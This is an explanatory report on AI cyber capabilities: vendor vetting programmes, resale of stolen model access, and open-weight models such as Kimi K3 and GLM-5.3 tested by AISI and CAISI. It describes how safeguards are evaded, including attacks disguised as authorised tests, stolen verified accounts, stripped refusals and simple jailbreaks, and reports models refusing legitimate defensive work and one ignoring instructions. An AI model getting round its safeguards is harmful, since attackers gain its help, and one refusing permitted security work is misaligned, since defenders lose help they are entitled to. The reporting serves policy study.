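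The two companies' approaches have since become more similar. By November, OpenAI was giving its strongest security model to a small group first, and Anthropic had publicly released a model of the class it once withheld. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* still describes the present as a "defender's window", a limited time to strengthen protections before advanced attack tools become common. Anthropic's original argument for Glasswing was similar, but the two companies drew different conclusions about how many defenders to admit.

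### Anthropic's and Google's present rules

Anthropic now also has a Cyber Verification Program for security professionals. According to Cycode, a security company that has joined it, Anthropic blocks all users from activities with little or no legitimate use, such as writing ransomware or stealing data in bulk. It also blocks activities that defenders need to do too, such as exploiting vulnerabilities, but verified users can unlock these.

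The programme used to have a single level of access but, according to Anthropic, has had three since Claude Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. Organisations that use Anthropic's enterprise plan or build their own software on its models can apply for any of them. Independent researchers and bug bounty hunters can get only one, Defense Access. Applicants provide identity details, describe their work and attest to security measures that depend on the level. Nobody needs verification for ordinary work such as reviewing code or sorting security alerts.

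Like OpenAI, Anthropic wants to be able to see what verified users do. An earlier version of its rules required these users to let the company retain their data, though a customer with a zero-retention agreement could set up a separate workspace for security work. Verification does not prevent every mistaken refusal. An email Anthropic (2026) sent to a customer in September explains how to contest a block on work that the customer's approval should cover.

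Google launched its Fairwind Program on 2 September with more than 650 partners, according to *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026). Governments, operators of critical infrastructure and makers of widely used software get priority. The program's first model, Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, works with CodeMender, which finds flaws and writes and tests fixes. *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Google has since given vetted defenders the more powerful Gemini 4 Argon without its guardrails. Fairwind members were also the first to get Gemini 4 Carbon in late October, according to *Google Touts Powerful Cybersecurity Capabilities in Gemini 4 Carbon Model* (Kovacs, 2026).

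Google puts much of the responsibility on the member organisation. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* lists background checks on an applicant's security history and record of ethical work. Members may give access only to their own security, incident-response or penetration-testing teams, must track what those employees do, and cannot share or resell access. The background checks resemble those that Fortra and MDSec make before selling their testing tools. An AI company can also withdraw access after the sale, because the model stays on its own servers or its cloud partner's.

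### Who gets left out

Anthropic chose mostly large organisations for Glasswing. A company like Tarnfield Freight would not come close to affecting 100 million people. It would still benefit when Microsoft finds and fixes a flaw in Windows, because every customer who installs the update gets the fix. But Microsoft will not examine Tarnfield's own delivery portal, and Tarnfield is slow to install updates.

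TecnoAndroid's *Google Fairwind Program* objects more broadly that hospitals, small towns and medium-sized companies must keep using their old tools while others get much better ones. The article points out that this also endangers organisations with access, since attackers can use a compromised supplier to reach its customers.

Access also depended on geography. The countries that joined Glasswing in June included Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Japan and South Korea, all of which have close ties to the United States. In India only a small number of organisations got access, and nobody disclosed which, according to Free Press Journal's *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model*. A researcher in a country with no members could not have joined through a local employer.

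*OpenAI wants to put its most powerful model at all levels* (Gold, 2026) quotes Baker's reply that defence should not be reserved for "the Fortune 50 or the biggest fanciest companies". *OpenAI puts its money where its mouth is* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that OpenAI has since offered $1 billion in credits for defenders who cannot afford Daybreak. The credits are for government agencies and essential services with limited resources, so they help a small water company more than a small freight company.

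Others can get help from security firms and consultancies that OpenAI has approved to use its restricted models on clients' behalf (*Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands*, 2026). The client receives the findings and repairs but not access to the model. This would suit Tarnfield, which has nobody who could run such a model. It helps an independent researcher much less, because the researcher competes with these firms for work.

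Google has spent $36 million on 35 US clinics that give free security help to more than 1,250 hospitals, school districts and local utilities. Any Google Cloud customer can also use CodeMender with ordinary public models. Anthropic has said it will widen Glasswing's geographic reach and make the tools developed for it available to trusted security teams on request.

Some users with access still consider it too limited. The Vanguard USA reports that security researchers complain that Daybreak Blue puts them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the guardrails removed. OpenAI's own test supports this complaint for the most advanced tasks, of which Blue completed only 2%. Daybreak Red would remove most of Blue's refusals, but it has stricter conditions.

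### Who decides

TecnoAndroid also objects that a private company is making a decision with public consequences. No law or public authority sets Google's criteria, Google need not explain a rejection, and a rejected applicant has nowhere to appeal. The European Union's AI Act regulates AI systems by risk but does not cover who should get access to defensive ones. Google publishes a list of the kinds of checks it makes, but applicants cannot tell from the list how Google weighs the results.

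Baker told Gold that OpenAI did not think it should be among the "sole determinants" of who gets its tools, and that it would take guidance from the White House. OpenAI says its principle is to use objective criteria, such as identity verification, so that legitimate defenders of any size can qualify. These criteria would address some of the criticism if outsiders could see how OpenAI applied them. White House guidance would make decisions about access more accountable to Americans, but a hospital in Italy might not find them any fairer. Customers who already have approval can use Anthropic's procedure to contest a block, but applicants cannot use it to appeal a rejection.

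If Fortra turns down a tester, they can still defend a client reasonably well with Metasploit or Sliver. An applicant refused access to the best AI models may have a comparable alternative in the free ones, depending on how far those lag behind.

The companies also learn a lot from their members' work. In late October OpenAI told some Daybreak Blue members that it would use data from their personal accounts to improve its models, even if they had opted out of sharing it. Johnson reports that members were angry because they thought they might be training a competitor. OpenAI's Fouad Matin replied that they could still opt out of training, and that the company would use the data only to prevent abuse. He described a narrower use than the original message, which mentioned safeguards only as one example of how the data would improve the models. OpenAI has to see what members do to monitor them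 for misuse, so members have to trust it with their unpublished discoveries.

### Stolen accounts and false claims

A verified account is valuable to a thief because the model's safeguards are weaker for verified users. Phishing-resistant logins and hardware keys make the account harder to take over, and restricting access to approved networks limits what a thief can do with a stolen access key. These measures offer less protection if an intruder controls a computer on which the defender is already logged in. Companies then have to notice unusual activity, which is one reason they insist on monitoring and keeping data.

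Thieves collect credentials for AI services in large numbers. Help Net Security's *Attackers turn to AI for help identifying files worth stealing* describes one operation that searched the internet for files exposed by mistake and gathered 2,975 working keys and passwords from 1,742 machines between 5 April and 23 May 2026. These included credentials for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's Gemini, but there is no indication that any belonged to verified defenders.

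Operators have also obtained help from models by presenting their attacks as authorised tests. Vetting makes this lie riskier because the company knows who told it, but it does not prevent a real professional from misusing approved access. The alleged ringleader of the group arrested in Seoul had worked as a penetration tester, and an identity check would probably have confirmed his experience.

### The trade in stolen model access

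Some attackers break into companies' cloud accounts to use the AI models those companies pay for. Google's incident-response staff at Mandiant handled several such cases in 2026, according to Help Net Security. The fraudulent charges passed $100,000 in a day in some cases, and reached $1 million in the worst before anyone stopped the abuse.

The thieves resell the access through underground shops that Google calls "LLM Mixers". The shops charge between $0.10 and $25 per million tokens for leading models and others whose safeguards no longer work. The attacker who used ARTEX to steal iPhone app certificates paid less, spending at most $1,500 on tokens that would have cost between $3,600 and $900,000 at the shops. Buyers probably pay the higher prices because they want a stronger model than the cheap ones, or because they don't want an account in their own name. In the second case, stolen access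 gets them past identity checks, since the records lead investigators to the victim.

The easiest remedy is to revoke the stolen credentials, but a fast attacker can do a lot first. Google describes a botnet, a group of compromised machines under one operator's control, that used leaked credentials to make millions of requests to AI models in about 24 hours before someone revoked the credentials. Even two million requests in that time would be more than 20 a second. The botnet could no longer use those credentials, but its operator may soon have obtained others.

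The evidence on account bans has the same gap. Anthropic's 832 bans show that it can find misuse, and the Chinese espionage group lost its use of Claude when Anthropic closed its accounts. Neither shows how many banned users opened new accounts or bought access from someone else. A ban can interrupt an attack that depends on one provider, and it gives investigators a record of what the attacker asked for. But an attacker can switch to another company's model, as one ARTEX operator did, and a provider cannot ban anyone from an open-weight model they have already downloaded.

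## Kimi K3: when a capable model can be downloaded

Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, released its model Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. It was at first available only through hosted services, but Moonshot had promised to publish the weights, the numerical parameters that make up the model, by 27 July. Once the weights were public, Moonshot could no longer stop an attacker by closing an account. On 23 July AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment of the model's hacking ability, which they updated on 12 August.

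### The joint assessment

The institutes used ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in exploiting known Chrome flaws, and The Last Ones, the simulated company network. The table shows the results CAISI published. The American models' ExploitBench score comes from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, had been the strongest open-weight model in June.

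| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Best US closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws exploited to run code | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in The Last Ones | 11 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Attempts that finished The Last Ones | – | 1 of 10 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 |

TechInformed points out that step 17 is less than halfway through the work in The Last Ones, because later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge.

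Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks. The institutes tested the American models with their safeguards off, so an ordinary customer might have found a smaller difference between the models than the table shows.

The Decoder offers a possible reason why Kimi K3 did so much better on general tests than on these. Michael Kratsios, a US government science adviser, has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable, which means training a model on Fable's answers. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so the copied answers would include few exploits. This fits the scores, but so does the simpler explanation that Moonshot put little effort into training the model to write exploits.

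### What one success in ten means

An attacker can try again after a failure. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is 10%, that chance is about 65% after ten attempts and about 90% after 22.

The one-in-ten rate is very uncertain. A model with a true success rate of 3% would finish at least once in ten attempts about a quarter of the time, and a model with a true rate of 30% would finish no more than once about 15% of the time. In ten more attempts, the weaker model would have a 26% chance of finishing at least once, and the stronger model would have a 97% chance.

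Attempts on one real network would not be independent either. An operator could reuse passwords from a failed attempt in the next one, but the failure might also have alerted the staff or, as in Prinos and Brush's trials, made the security software stricter. A criminal who doesn't care which company is hit can avoid this problem by attacking ten similar networks once each, and the chance of getting into at least one is still 65%.

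These figures apply only to networks as weakly defended as The Last Ones. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" by itself if someone told it to and gave it a way in. At Tarnfield Freight, the attacker would first have to get through the delivery portal and would then face EDR software, which The Last Ones does not have.

### What a developer can no longer do after release

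Moonshot has since published the weights. According to TechInformed, the licence lets people use, change and redistribute the model, but companies that sell access to it may need a separate agreement. The licence is unlikely to deter criminals, and its commercial conditions don't apply to internal use anyway.

A company that keeps its model's weights private can screen requests, watch for misuse, close accounts, fix bypassed safeguards, or withdraw the model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that a developer permanently loses these options when it publishes the weights. The developer can still apply them to its own hosted service, but not to copies that users run elsewhere.

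The model's trained refusals remain, but people with the weights can often remove them easily. Few may need to, since DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused one of AISI's tasks but complied after the testers asked a few more times. CAISI warned in its assessment of GLM-5.2 that users who host an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, no matter how well these resist manipulation through ordinary requests.

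Kimi K3's size makes it hard to run. Its weights take up 1.4 terabytes, according to Forkast, far more than an ordinary computer can hold in memory. Attackers can rent suitable machines or choose a smaller model, such as Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Flash, which has 320 billion parameters, about a ninth as many as Kimi K3.

A developer can also limit what a model learns before release. In October, Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro after removing cyber-related material from its training data and practice tasks. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* reports that the model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's internal hacking test, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures. It still did better than Kimi K3. Users can't switch off this protection as they can a filter on requests, though someone with suitable data could try to train the missing skills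 back in.

### How far open-weight models lag

AISI estimates the lag by finding an older closed model that performs about as well as a new open-weight one, then comparing their release dates. It gave the models five attempts at each of 70 narrow hacking tasks and ten runs on The Last Ones. On the narrow tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On The Last Ones, it got as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. AISI therefore puts the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

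Some of AISI's results fall outside this range. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a model five months older on the narrow tasks, but on The Last Ones it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best closed models of its time. Its lag on that test was therefore more than seven months. AISI treats the simulated networks as weaker evidence because it has few of them, and cannot tell whether a model stalled because it lacked a hacking skill or because it lost track of a long task. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

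The open-weight models were much cheaper. AISI calculated the costs below from the developers' advertised prices. The last column compares GLM-5.2 with Opus 4.6, and DeepSeek V4-Pro with Opus 4.5, on tasks that both models in the pair always solved.

| Model | Run of 100 million tokens on a simulated network | Average cost per narrow task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About $85 | $15.17 |
| GLM-5.2 | $46 | $6.12 |
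| Claude Opus 4.5 | About $85 | $12.50 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $1.19 | $0.28 |

An attacker could make about 70 runs with DeepSeek V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus. The extra runs would help if failures were mostly bad luck, but not if the model kept getting stuck at the same step. Someone running the model on their own hardware would have different costs.

When models improve quickly, a lag of a few months can mean a large difference in ability. AISI estimated in February that the length of tasks models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, a model four months ahead can complete tasks 1.8 times as long, and one seven months ahead 2.8 times as long.

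### GLM-5.3

AISI warned that its estimate did not show whether open-weight models would match the jump that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. In July, Drew Dennison of the code-security company Semgrep told SC Media that "nothing open-weight" was close to Mythos at producing working exploits (*More Mythos-like models are coming*). Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August.

*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's tests, simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 produced complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. In another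 test, the Flash version combined two known flaws into an exploit in eight hours, which took 20 minutes of a person's attention and cost $20.40.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has lobbied against Chinese open-weight models, so its conclusions need outside support. Its test conditions also seem to have differed from Lee and Brumley's, since Mythos Preview succeeded in about 14% of attempts in Anthropic's tests and roughly twice that in their study. But others agree that GLM-5.3 was the strongest open-weight model they had tested. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that GLM-5.3 completed three of Irregular's 13 multi-stage attacks at least once and refused none of the offensive tasks. Kimi K3 had been the first open-weight model to complete one, in August, according to Realtid's *Kinesisk AI hackade nätverk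 i test*. GPT-6 Astra completed nine of the ten attacks in a separate, slightly different set.

Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 sometimes reproduced published code from memory after being told not to. In a test where the model had to find flaws that researchers had planted in open-source programs, remembered code contributed to about 80% of successful runs. A model that remembers the original program can look for what has changed, but this won't help it find a flaw that was there from the start. Test scores may therefore overstate how well the model would do against unfamiliar software.

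Estimates of GLM-5.3's lag differ:

| Source | Model | Estimated lag on cyber tasks |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, as reported by The Straits Times | GLM-5.3 | About 4 months |
| Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

The disagreement is about whether open-weight models have caught up with Mythos Preview or only with its predecessors. GLM-5.3 was released in August, four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so a lag of six or seven months would mean it had only matched models from January or February, before the jump. Anthropic's ExploitBench result supports the shorter lag for writing exploits, but that is only one part of an intrusion. Barry's estimate, published by the research group Epoch AI, combines several tests and is longer than the four-month average lag that Epoch found for general ability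 earlier in the year.

### The dispute over restrictions

*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes two public responses in July to reports that the United States might restrict access to Chinese open-weight models. The Little Tech Association wrote to the government on behalf of 179 founders and companies, asking that safeguards depend on a model's abilities, users and deployment rather than on whether its weights were public. Two days later, Microsoft, NVIDIA, Meta, Hugging Face and others argued that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. OpenAI and Anthropic did not sign, and were arguing the opposite in Washington that week. Both sides had money at stake, since free models take customers from OpenAI and Anthropic but create demand for NVIDIA's chips.

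The best-known example in favour of open weights is Hugging Face, whose staff used GLM-5.2 to analyse the July intrusion after commercial models refused. Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) accepts that Chinese models could contain hidden backdoors, but notes that a ban would have stopped an American company from using GLM-5.2 to defend itself. Schneier on Security's *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (2026) adds that blocking models' security abilities holds back research, and reports that Claude Fable 5 refused to edit the essay because of its topic. Vetting programmes are meant to prevent such refusals, but a company under attack may not have time to apply.

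Open-weight models also help defenders who cannot send their data to an outside company. A testing firm can examine a client's unfixed flaws on its own machines, and no provider can change or withdraw the model during the job. These models can also be inexpensive. Semgrep found that GLM-5.2 detected one common type of access-control flaw slightly better than Claude Code, at about $0.17 per flaw. Metz reports in *A hacking competition shows the power of China's approach to AI* that the security company Tenzai used Z.ai's models to win a three-month contest to find flaws in real organisations' networks.

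Countries without a leading AI company have another reason to want open weights. On 12 June 2026 the US Department of Commerce told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide its Mythos and Fable models to any foreigner, even one living in the United States. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans quickly enough, so it switched the models off for everyone. International access to Fable returned on 1 July. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that such countries should keep copies of open-weight models and the machines to run them. They estimate that this would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars, compared with billions to compete with the leading developers. However, the models would be somewhat behind those of a well-equipped attacker.

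The case for restrictions is that attackers benefit from the same privacy, low cost and permanence. *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models* (2026), from the British defence institute RUSI, notes that most documented criminal use up to September involved closed models. This is weak reassurance, because companies that run closed models can detect and report misuse, while nobody can monitor a model on a criminal's own server. The FBI later found that attackers mostly connected ARTEX to Chinese models.

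Banning the use of Chinese models in the United States would do little about this, because the ban would bind American companies but not foreign attackers. Limits on publishing weights would be more effective, but for now that decision is mainly up to Chinese developers and their government. Some are becoming more cautious. Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks for safety testing and gave selected partners early access, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Gabriel Wagner of the consultancy Concordia AI told Baptista and Chen that, as far as he knew, no Chinese developer had publicly given safety as a reason for such a delay before. China has also proposed export controls on AI technology for generating malware and finding flaws.

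Even strict limits might only delay the spread of these abilities. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that better methods halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, so more developers can reach that level each year. They also compare open weights to the encryption software whose export the United States tried and failed to control in the 1990s. The comparison works well for a published model, which anyone can copy, but less well for an unpublished one, because few organisations can afford to train a similar model from scratch.

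### Whether defenders can use the time

AISI describes the lag of four to seven months as a window in which defenders with the best closed models can prepare. That may be too short for many of them to install patches. Most of WannaCry's victims had not installed the patch two months after its release, and almost half of the PaperCut installations that Huntress tracked were too old to receive a patch. *a year to fix security*, on jyn.dev, argues that installing fixes is harder than writing them, since critical systems may need an in-person visit or a carefully staged update to avoid an interruption.

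The lag also protects software makers more than their customers. While attackers have weaker models, a company like Microsoft can use a stronger one to find and fix flaws that the attackers' models would miss. But once a patch reveals a flaw, a weaker model may be able to exploit it, as the DeepSeek model did in the PaperCut campaign. Tarnfield's safety then depends on how quickly it installs the patch, regardless of whether the best open-weight model is four months behind or seven.

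The more flaws software makers fix during the window, the more updates Tarnfield has to install, and it took more than six weeks to install the one for its delivery portal. Turning on automatic updates where possible would help more than studying each new flaw. Tarnfield could also use the months to close old supplier logins and divide its network, so that an intruder who got in through the portal could not easily reach the payroll server.
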